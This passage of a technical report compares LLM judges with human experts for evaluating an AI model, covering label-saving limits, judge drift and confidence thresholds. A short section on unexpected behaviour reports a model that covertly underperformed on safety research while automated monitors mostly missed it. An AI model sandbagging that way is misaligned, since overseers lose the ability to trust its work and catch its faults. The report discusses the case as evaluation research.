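| Better of two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Four per pair | 41.7% of winners changed |
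| Pass or fail | 710 sections of letters explaining test results to cancer patients | Two per section | The judge missed 10% of serious errors |

The first figure may overstate the problem, since it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. Most judges were about as close to the panel's typical mark as the experts were on the nursing records, but every judge was further from it than the experts on the medical reports.

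The direction of the changes is more worrying. On the medical reports, the judge raised the average mark for succinctness by 1.31 points out of 5 and the mark for accuracy by 0.66, but lowered the mark for thoroughness by 0.48. A hospital that chose a system on these marks would tend to get long summaries and trust their accuracy too much.

When comparing discharge summaries, the experts preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4% of the time, and called 8% a tie. The judge chose the model's text 33.7% of the time and never declared a tie. All six judges leaned towards the model's text, several of them further than the model that had written the summaries, so self-preference cannot be the main reason. Pakull and colleagues suspect that judges favour a style that language models share. With only 35 pairs, the share of changed winners could be from 27% to 58%.

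The pass-or-fail test is closest to a safety check. The best judge caught 90% of the errors that either of two oncologists had marked as major or critical, but it also raised many false alarms. The worst, MedGemma, caught only 13% despite its extra medical training, so a specialised model is not necessarily a safer choice.

One result from this audit supports the claim that written rules don't fully capture expertise. The judges learned part of the experts' standard from examples but not from rules. When the researchers gave the six judges the written rules used to train the human raters, every judge's marks moved further from the experts' on average. When they gave the judges examples of experts' marks instead, three of the six clearly improved. Examples also improved all six judges' choices between discharge summaries, by up to 14 percentage points.

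Examples did not help consistently, though. On the pass-or-fail test, they raised one judge's detection rate by about 17 points and lowered another's by 15, while the written rules helped four of the six judges. No type of prompt improved any judge in all three formats. A bank that has validated its judge on pass-or-fail verdicts should therefore validate it again before using it to compare two versions of the assistant.

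Pakull and colleagues also report that judges departed most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This is partly because their measure, which compares the spread of human marks with the spread of the judge's marks, heavily penalises any departure from a unanimous panel. By the simpler measure of distance from the panel's typical mark, the judges did slightly better when the experts agreed.

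### Missing evidence

Some mistakes cannot be detected from the answer alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its passages did not contain enough information to say, but one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it caught the mistake when it was also given the passages.

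Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on several public datasets, changing only what the judge saw. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Their Youden's J rose from about 0.15, which is close to useless, to nearly 0.6.

A better judge did not make up for the missing source document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document their balanced accuracies were within about 0.02 of each other. On the RAGTruth dataset, even the weakest judge with the document found errors more accurately than the strongest judge without it.

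This only partly supports using experts. A person who had not seen the passages would also have accepted the answer about the second floor, and Kumar and colleagues did not test people. If the bank can identify the relevant document, the easiest remedy is to show it to the judge. Experts have an advantage when nobody has identified the document, for instance when a branch manager notices that the assistant used last year's fee schedule.

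An expert can also help decide what the judge should see, because extra material can make the judge less accurate. When the judge received an unrelated document of the same length as the source, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. A correct reference answer helped with questions that have only one right answer. But on news summaries, adding a good human summary to the original article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge began to reject true statements that the human summary had left out. If the bank gave its judge one reference answer to an open question about mortgage options, the judge might also reject good answers that mention different options.

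The judge rarely needs the whole document. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but raised a few more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer. On long documents, however, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

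This check may not need a language model. A small entailment model that compared each claim with the source found about as many errors as the judge did and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. This is much better than Sinha's result with entailment scores, and it makes HCAT's approach look more promising for answers that stay close to their source. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the same model was barely better than chance.

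A judge's mistakes matter more if the assistant revises its answers in response to the judge. In one experiment, models revised their answers to follow a set of instructions, and a program checked the results. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first, 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when the models were told to revise without feedback.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions before the relevant tests and divided them into 83 claims. Only 32 of the 81 claims they tested met the standard they had set. The smaller effects therefore need confirmation. The benefit of showing the judge its source has stronger support, since it appeared in all 11 parts of the dataset of checked claims.

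### Unexpected behaviour

A rubric covers only the faults that its author thought of. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research. Staff had noticed the problem, but automated monitors had mostly missed it. Testers can write a check for this behaviour now that someone has described it, but people who knew what good work looked like had to notice it first. This advantage of using experts is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the faults that both people and machines have overlooked.

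### Replies from supporters of judges

Supporters of judges can answer that many of these failures come from vague criteria. It is much easier to agree on whether an answer gives the dose than on how to rate its reasoning from 1 to 5. In the Mayo Clinic study of questions about surgery, the judge had narrow categories and the approved guidance, and it agreed with physicians on 93% of exchanges. Williams and colleagues themselves contrast their results with HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI. Its physicians wrote separate criteria for each case, such as whether the answer names the right medicine and dose, and the judge decided only whether the answer met each one. GPT-4.1 matched the human experts on all 34 criteria examined.

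EuroExec reports a similar result for people. When two experts each gave a general mark to the same answer, their marks had a correlation of 0.29, which rose to 0.52 when they used the checklist for that question. But breaking a general rubric into parts is not enough. In RAND's tests, judges that scored criteria separately were consistently less accurate than judges that used a single rubric. HealthBench's criteria probably worked because physicians had written them for each specific case.

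The experts' work would therefore shift to writing the criteria, which takes somebody who knows what a good answer contains, and the bank would need criteria for 10,000 questions. It could write detailed criteria for the few hundred questions where a mistake would be most serious and use a general rubric for the rest. Even then, the criteria for closing a dead customer's account would catch the problem with the joint account only if their author had thought of it.

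Another reply is that newer judges may close the gaps. The Rwandan and German studies used models that are now well behind the best. Models have also become much better at the work itself. The top score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when it was released, and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

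A model that can do a task should be better at judging it, but neither of these results tests that directly. The evidence from Kumar and colleagues also suggests that a stronger judge will not make up for not having seen a document. It makes sense to repeat the comparison with experts whenever a much better judge appears, and to hand a check over to the judge once it passes that comparison.

Supporters of judges also point out that people get tired, cost a lot and disagree with each other. In Rwanda, two clinicians marking the same answer had an average kappa of 0.32, even after discussing their largest differences, while two runs of the same judge reached 0.90. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other people more than any judge favoured answers from its own model family.

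These are good reasons to use experts sparingly, but weaker reasons to replace them, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time, as the essay study showed. Judges also agreed with clinicians less (kappa of 0.22) than clinicians agreed with each other. Even the researchers most critical of judges see a use for them. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a judge could flag texts for clinicians to review, if the hospital accepts that some errors will be missed. Williams and colleagues would let panels of judges screen out clearly unsuitable models.

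### Which checks to give to experts

The table shows who does each check better, based on current evidence. "Strong" means that several studies or datasets support the claim, "moderate" that one good study does, and "weak" that the support comes from small samples, single cases or inference.

| Check | Who does it better | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer meet a narrow, explicit criterion? | A judge, at far lower cost and with similar accuracy | Strong in medicine, where the Mayo Clinic study and HealthBench agree |
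| Does the answer agree with a source the judge can see? | A judge or entailment model, because of cost | Strong that the source helps; weak on how people compare |
| Which of several clearly unequal models is best? | A judge, because of cost | Moderate: the judge in EuroExec gave the same order as the experts |
| How large is the difference between two models? | Experts, or a judge calibrated on their marks | Moderate: the judge in EuroExec exaggerated differences |
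| Is a long piece of professional work good enough to use? | Experts | Moderate: Epoch and the essay study point this way, but neither is a full comparison |
| Is the answer biased against a group of people? | Experts who know the local population | Moderate: every judge failed in Rwanda, but all were older models |
| Does a clinical text contain a serious error? | Experts, with a judge to flag likely cases | Moderate: the best judge in the German audit missed 10% and the worst 87% |
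| Which of two clinical texts is better? | Experts | Weak: a large difference, but only 35 pairs |
| Did the assistant miss a document it should have used? | Someone who knows the documents | Weak: an inference from how judges fail without their source |
| Is the model doing something nobody expected? | People who know the work | Weak: individual cases, including OpenAI's report |

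## How many human labels a judge can save, and when the correction fails

The bank needs human labels to correct the judge's score, even for the checks that the judge does well. A good judge reduces the number of labels needed, but there is a mathematical limit that allows only a small reduction when the model under test is very good. Some testers try to avoid this limit by reusing labels from an earlier model, which is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models.

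### The sample efficiency factor

The sample efficiency factor is how many times more human labels the bank would need for the same precision if it had no judge. When people label a random sample, the factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. The bank's ρ² is 0.47, so its factor is at most 1.9, even though the judge agrees with people on 89% of answers. With 10,000 unlabelled answers the factor is about 1.8, which makes the bank's 400 labels worth about 730. The judge has therefore saved some 330 labels, or 11 hours of marking. However many more answers it scored, the 400 labels would never be worth more than 760.

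Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average over many samples) can beat this limit. PPI++ already reaches it. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts and assumes the tester learns the judge's error rates from labels on the model under test.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

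The main theorem in the same work covers a judge that agrees with people no more often than the model gives good answers. If 90% of the model's answers are good and the judge agrees with people on 50% to 90% of all answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor cannot exceed 2.

Dorner and colleagues treat the two percentages as measures of ability. For example, on questions with only two options, a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key agrees with the true key exactly as often as it is right, so the condition means that the judge is no better at the task than the model. Put more plainly, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people no more often than a judge that passes every answer unread, which would agree with them 90% of the time.

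The proof is based on the best possible split of the judge's mistakes between good and bad answers. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, and the judge agrees with people on 900. It makes 100 mistakes. If they are all on bad answers, the judge has passed everything and its verdicts are worthless. In the best case, they are all on good answers, so the judge fails all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Its passes are then completely reliable, but an answer it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. In this case ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, ρ² rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds it.

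The bank's judge does not meet the condition, because it agrees with people on 89% of answers and only 75% of the answers are good. The theorem therefore allows a factor above 2, but the judge's actual correlation does not. If the assistant improves while the judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70, the saving shrinks:

| Good answers | Agreement | ρ² | Highest possible factor | 400 labels are worth at most |
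|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 730 |
| 75% | 88.8% | 0.47 | 1.9 | 760 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 0.37 | 1.6 | 640 |
| 95% | 93.8% | 0.27 | 1.4 | 540 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 430 |

As the share of good answers grows, agreement keeps rising but the judge becomes less useful. When 99% of the answers are good, about seven in eight of the answers the judge fails are good, so the bank learns little from a fail.

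A judge can agree closely with people and still save no labels. If 95% of the answers are good and a judge fails 5% of all answers at random, it will agree with people 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate will be correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, and the bank cannot know that this average is correct unless it labels as many answers as it would have needed without the judge.

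### Results on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers as the key for scoring others. They focused on the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had compared the answers of six models, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

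The factor rose in every case when the researchers scored each MMLU answer by the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave it, instead of by the model's verdict. It went slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. The bank could easily make the same change, because PPI++ works with probabilities as well as with passes and fails.

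All these models are now old. The theorem still holds for newer ones, but newer judges may meet its condition more or less often.

### Why high agreement can still reverse a ranking

Correcting the judge gains the bank little, but relying on its raw scores could lead the bank to pick the worse of two versions of the assistant. At 89% agreement, the judge misjudges 11% of the answers. Its score is 11 points too high if all those mistakes are wrong passes, and 11 points too low if they are all wrong fails. The errors could go in opposite directions on the old and new versions, so 89% agreement on both guarantees the right order only if the versions differ by more than 22 points. Guaranteeing it for a 5-point difference would require agreement above 97.5%.

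Most judges will not be as lopsided as that, but a judge that scores models better than itself tends to make errors that distort their ranking. Suppose again that the questions have two options and the judge's answers serve as the key. A model then loses a mark whenever it gets a question right that the judge got wrong. If all the models are right wherever the judge is right, their ranking is exactly reversed.

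Dorner and colleagues found a similar effect on MMLU with GPT-4 as the judge, which was 84% accurate. They simulated better versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers, and scoring these versions against GPT-4's answers badly distorted the ranking. Using Llama 3 70B as the judge, with 79% accuracy, also scrambled the ranking of the ten real models. Human labels can correct such a judge's scores, but the judge then saves almost no labels. In the two-option case, it increases the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.125, so 400 labels used with the judge are worth no more than 450 used alone.

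Low agreement can be harmless by comparison. In another experiment, an artificial judge gave the correct label only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not favour any of them. Agreement does not measure whether mistakes favour one model, so the bank has to compare the judge's errors on each version separately.

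### When a judge can save more

A judge can save more than half the labels if it makes far fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is less than 1, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. The bank's judge misjudges 11.25% of answers, and the assistant gets 25% wrong, so ε is 0.45 and the limit is 4.4. The judge's actual correlation allows a factor of only 1.9, so this limit is loose.

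The judge in the Mayo Clinic study could have reduced the number of physician labels needed by more than a factor of 2. It misjudged 85 responses, while the assistant got 357 wrong, which implies a ρ² of about 0.70 and a reduction by a factor of up to 3.4. A hospital with such a judge could get the precision of 1,000 physician labels from about 300.

That judge was the same model as the assistant, so its advantage came from its approved guidance and simpler task. A reference answer or a tool that runs the model's code can also give a judge an advantage. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, showing the judge the source document raised Youden's J from about 0.15 to nearly 0.6. If half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, ρ² equals J², so the factor would rise from about 1.02 to 1.5, a large improvement that still would not halve the human labelling.

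Developers of a new frontier model may have no stronger model to use as the judge. The judge's advantage then has to come from extra information or from a task that is easier to check than to do, such as a coding problem with good tests. Long professional reports mostly aren't easier to check than to write.

A low score on a hard benchmark doesn't make a large saving likely either. Claude Fable 5 matched a professional on 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a judge that marked every project as a fail would agree with the human graders 84% of the time. The theorem also holds with passes and fails swapped, so a real judge would have to agree with the graders on more than 84% of projects to save more than half the labels.

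A newer and larger judge may not be enough either. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B assess answers to biology questions by the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B. The judge received Gemma 3's reasoning but not its final choice. Gemma 3 answered about 77% of the questions correctly, but the judge's verdicts matched the answer key only about 67% of the time. The judge's error rates imply a label-saving factor of about 1.03 in biology and 1.6 in mathematics.

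### Workers' ratings of AI responses

When the human verdicts are more subjective, a judge can save almost no human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* compared 33 judge configurations from six model families with US workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from occupations they had worked in. On the nine-point scale, 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits. Workers gave at least a 7 to 61.1% of the 4,501 test responses. Among the judges, that share ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

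These judges were better at ordering responses than at deciding which were acceptable. Given two responses to the same task with different ratings, the median configuration matched the workers' order 63% of the time, counting ties as half. That was no better than a simple statistical model based on the words in the response, which reached 64% after training on other workers' ratings. Choosing the judge that ordered responses best led to an average error of 10.5 points in the estimated share of acceptable responses, compared with 5.8 points when choosing the judge that came closest to the right share on a separate set of tasks.

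When the researchers calibrated for the average rating and then applied the pass mark of 7, the median error in the share accepted was still 10.7 points. Calibrating directly for acceptance reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

Even the best judge had a ρ² of only 0.085, which limits the factor to 1.09, so 400 human labels combined with that judge would give at most the precision of 437 labels alone. The study's main correction method did worse, giving wider intervals than the human ratings alone at every label count tested. Each response had only one rating, so part of the disagreement between judges and humans was noise in the ratings, which no judge could predict.

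LLM judges of student essays fall between these results and the bank's. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 judges with human scores and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.56. Correlations in that range could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

### Reusing labels from another model

The limits above assume that the bank learns the judge's error rates from scratch for each model. If the bank already knew them from the last version of the assistant, it could use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the judge's score on the new version without any new labels. But the corrected score could be wrong if the judge's error rates have changed.

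In the earlier example of a more fluent version, the judge's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.50, so its score rose from 78.75% to 82.4% although the true pass rate fell from 75% to 72%. If the bank applies the old error rates to both, most of the formula cancels out and leaves

estimated difference = difference in the judge's scores / J

The judge's scores differ by 3.65 points, and dividing by 0.65 gives 5.6. The bank would conclude that the new version is 5.6 points better when it is really 3 points worse, which is a larger error than it would have made without the correction.

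Dividing by J is meant to undo the judge's shrinking of real differences, but when the error rates differ, it also magnifies the false part of the difference. Fiedler derives the resulting error in the new version's score:

error = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / J

Here θ is the new version's true pass rate and J is measured on the old version. In the bank's case, sensitivity is unchanged and specificity has dropped by 0.20, so the error is 0.28 × 0.20 / 0.65, or 8.6 points. With a J of 0.20 and the same drop in specificity, the error would be 28 points.

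Fiedler's biology test shows how badly this can fail with real models. He imagined a team that had labels for its current model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but none for a challenger, Gemma 3 12B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen and only 0.09 on Gemma, mainly because it marked about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers as wrong but only 1% of Qwen's.

| Method | Labels used | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
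|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw scores | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | One set, all on Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | A full set on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | Half a set on each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

A team that reused its labels would have rejected the better model with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it overestimated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

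Checking whether J is the same on both models would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma's true lead in mathematics was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind. When the bank compares two versions, it should therefore divide its 400 labels between them rather than use them all on the old one.

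Checking J also requires labels on the new model, which uses up much of the saving. If the bank labelled 100 random answers from the new version, about 28 would be bad. With so few bad answers, its estimate of specificity would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the bank could barely detect a drop from 0.70 to 0.50. Fiedler suggests sharing error rates only after testers have established that the rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models.

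Testers cannot avoid human labels by correcting for a bias they assume the judge has. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on a set of machine-written summaries. People also gave longer summaries higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79, so the correction made the method worse at finding the best ones. It helped only where people did not share the judge's preference.

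Reusing a calibration on new questions has a similar weakness. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied a calibration learned from one collection of public votes on chatbots to two others. The ratings were almost as accurate as before, but intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 71% of the time in one collection and 82% in the other. Recalculating the intervals' width with human data from the new collections raised this to about 94%. A bank that changes its questions could therefore get a reasonable estimate with a misleading margin of error.

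### How judges age

A judge can become less accurate without changing when the models it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem. They trained the judges on solutions from older, weaker models and tested them on solutions from newer, stronger ones. All nine judges, built from three base models with three training methods each, did worse on the newer solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

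Retraining on the newer solutions improved all nine judges, by up to 7.6 points. Stronger models may therefore explain part of the decline by making mistakes that are harder to spot, but not all of it. The retrained judges also did nearly as well on the older solutions as judges trained on those. Almost every judge was less accurate on problems it had not seen in training, by as much as 10 points. Singh and colleagues studied judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A large general-purpose model with no special training as a judge may lose accuracy more slowly.

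The bank may also have to replace its judge. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to one of the 12 judges, Claude Sonnet 4. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and in every pair the newer one was harsher or more lenient. With the largest shift, a school that switched judges between two years would have seen its results fall by 133 points on a scale of 1,000, even if the essays were equally good. Calibrating both judges on essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

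An average shift like this is easy to correct, but other changes are not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), three pairs of judges scored 300 proposals based on machine-learning papers. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which a tester could mostly adjust for. But Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a team had selected the best 30% with it instead of version 3.1, the selection would have changed by 59%. The new judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed the change.

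Zhang and Yang recommend running a new judge on a set of items of known quality before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. If nearly all the scores are the same, testers should not use the judge. If the new judge ranks the items differently from the old one, by more than its usual variation between runs, they should rescore everything with the new judge, because no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. If only the average has moved, calibration is enough. The 93% figure applied to research proposals, and the same judge's scores still separated good from bad in code reviews, so the bank would need to run this check on its own documents.

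A newer judge model may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

### When to collect new labels

Human labels describe particular answers, so they remain valid when the judge changes. The bank can run the new judge on its 400 labelled answers and recalculate the correction without new human labels. When the assistant changes, it produces new answers that the old labels don't cover.

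| What has changed | Are the old labels still usable? | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | Yes | Run the new judge on the labelled answers and recalculate the correction |
| The assistant | Only for the old version | Label a random sample of the new answers |
| The documents or test questions | Only for the old run | Label a random sample from the new run |
| The bank's standard for a good answer | No | Write a new rubric and label again |
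| Nothing, as far as the bank knows | Yes | Rescore a fixed set of answers regularly |

The last row matters because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts, and catching the smallest would have taken about 100. If the bank has to change the judge and the assistant at the same time, it should also run the new judge on the old assistant's answers. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in score comes from the assistant or the judge.

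## Choosing which answers people check, and how many

A random sample of human labels corrects the pass rate. But to decide whether staff can rely on a particular answer, the bank should have people check the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Most testers need both kinds of check and have to divide their labels between them.

In selective evaluation, testers accept an individual verdict from the judge only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and a person or a stronger judge handles the rest. Unlike HCAT's 90% guarantee, this method limits the error rate among the accepted verdicts.

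### Accepting only confident verdicts

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for setting the threshold for judges that choose the better of two answers. The same calculation works for pass-or-fail verdicts, since it needs only a confidence score and a human label for each verdict.

The obvious ways to measure a judge's confidence are to take the probability it gives to its own verdict or to ask it for a number. Both overestimated how often people would agree with the judge, even when the judge was GPT-4. Jung and colleagues instead use simulated annotators. They show the judge five choices made by one real person and ask it to judge a new pair, then repeat this with examples from four other people. The confidence is the average probability that the five runs give to the winning answer, so it is low when the runs disagree.

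On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 percentage points to 9.5. Examples with randomly assigned preferences reduced the gap to 11.3, so imitating real people accounted for little of the improvement. Real preferences mattered more on a set of summaries, where the gap was 3.9 points with them and 7.9 with random ones.

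The testers then use a labelled calibration set to find the threshold:

1. Start with a very high threshold. Count the verdicts above it and how many of them disagree with the human label.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. For a 90% bound, this is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
3. If the bound is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
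4. Stop when the bound exceeds the target, and use the last threshold that met it.

Suppose the bank will accept a disagreement rate of 10% and applies this to its 400 labelled answers. The table shows three of the steps.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.78 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 10.3% |

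The bank would choose 0.85. At 0.78 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The choice of 0.85 could still be wrong, since about one calibration set in ten could produce a threshold that is too lenient.

The judge gives a verdict on 50% of answers, a fraction called the acceptance share. In the full run of 10,000, the judge would decide 5,000 answers and get about 300 of them wrong. One person would need about four weeks to mark the other 5,000. A stricter target also needs more labels. To show with the same confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%, the bank would need 230 accepted verdicts with no disagreements.

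Jung and colleagues reduce the cost by trying a cheap judge first and moving to a stronger one only when the cheap one's confidence is low. They tested this on summaries of online posts, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in turn, with 500 labels for calibration and a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of runs, and the method accepted a verdict in 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged everything. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without an upper bound to allow for chance, it accepted a similar share (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows why the margin for chance matters.

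The answers the judges decline are also harder for people to judge. On chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the judges accepted, compared with 82% on pairs the judges declined. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore less certain on a declined answer than on an accepted one.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes people in its cost calculation. It sets two thresholds that divide items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. In the paper's tests, this cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit.

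### Raising the acceptance share

Later methods try to accept more verdicts at the same error rate. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) corrects for judges that prefer whichever answer comes first by running the judge on both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but only 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so SCOPE treats the verdict as uncertain.

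SCOPE also uses a more lenient rule for the threshold. With a permitted error rate α, it accepts as many verdicts as it can while

errors among accepted verdicts − α × number accepted ≤ −1

The bank's threshold of 0.78 would pass this test, because 20 − 0.1 × 260 is −6. The bank could then accept at least 65% of verdicts instead of 50%. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the error rate is at most 10% only on average over many calibration sets and may be higher with the bank's own set. Jung and colleagues' rule gives 90% confidence in the threshold chosen, which is more useful to a bank that calibrates once and then relies on the result.

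Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on four open-weight judges with a target error rate of 10%. On MT-Bench, the judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of comparisons when they judged all of them. With SCOPE, the average error rate was just under 10% on every dataset, but the share of verdicts SCOPE accepted varied widely. On MT-Bench, it accepted 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B, while on RewardBench, an easier test, it accepted as many as 98% for Qwen2.5-32B. Lowering the target to 5% reduced Llama's share on MT-Bench to 7%. SCOPE needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which some commercial models do not provide, and its developers have not yet extended it to judging single answers.

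A judge's verdict may be uncertain only because the judge lacks a fact. In a second study, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the judge search the web and try again when its verdict was uncertain. If the new verdict fails a second threshold, the judge abstains. The researchers marked these cases for human review but did not carry out the review.

On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, searching raised the share of answers accepted by one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% when the permitted error rate was 20%. When the permitted rate was 10%, the same judge accepted only 2% of answers, even with searching. The share also depended on the model under test, and no judge accepted more than 51% of answers from the larger Llama 3.1 70B at the 20% target. The search results made the judge less sure for 14% to 29% of answers.

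The bank can apply the same idea by fetching more passages from its own documents before it sends an answer to a person. The threshold doesn't need recalculating every time the search results change. When the researchers repeated their searches three months later, fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the error rates stayed within the targets.

All these methods work best if a more confident judge is more often right. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this is not always true, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. The network learns to score each verdict that people agreed with higher, by at least a set margin, than each verdict they disagreed with.

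In tests with three newer judges, used one at a time, and a target of 85% agreement, this improved both the acceptance share and the proportion of runs that met the target.

| Dataset | Runs meeting the target, simulated annotators | Runs meeting the target, trained score | Acceptance share, simulated annotators | Acceptance share, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
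| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR summaries | 73.6% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 36.9% |

The procedure should meet its target in at least 90% of runs, so neither score was good enough on the last two datasets. The trained score is also expensive. It used about 3,000 training examples per dataset, and its network needs the judge's verdict under every possible subset of the examples from each simulated person. With five people and five examples each, that means running the judge 155 times per answer. A bank with 400 labels would do better to spend the money on human review.

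### When another label would help

An automated judge can be uncertain about an answer because it cannot predict what experts would say, or because it correctly predicts that they would disagree. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. If half the bank's lawyers think an answer about joint accounts is acceptable and half do not, asking one more lawyer will not settle the question, and the bank should clarify its rubric.

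*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two sources of doubt. The judge predicts how a group of experts would split on an answer, and a statistical model estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. Another label is likely to help if the prediction is worth little and the answer has few labels, but it adds little if the answer already has many labels that are evenly split.

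Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and chose a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by its total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so the bank could start with that rule and avoid the modelling.

The study also gives a reason not to ask a judge how sure it is. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how they would fall. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, but 15 when the description was very informative and the model's predictions were almost perfect.

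### Confident mistakes and random audits

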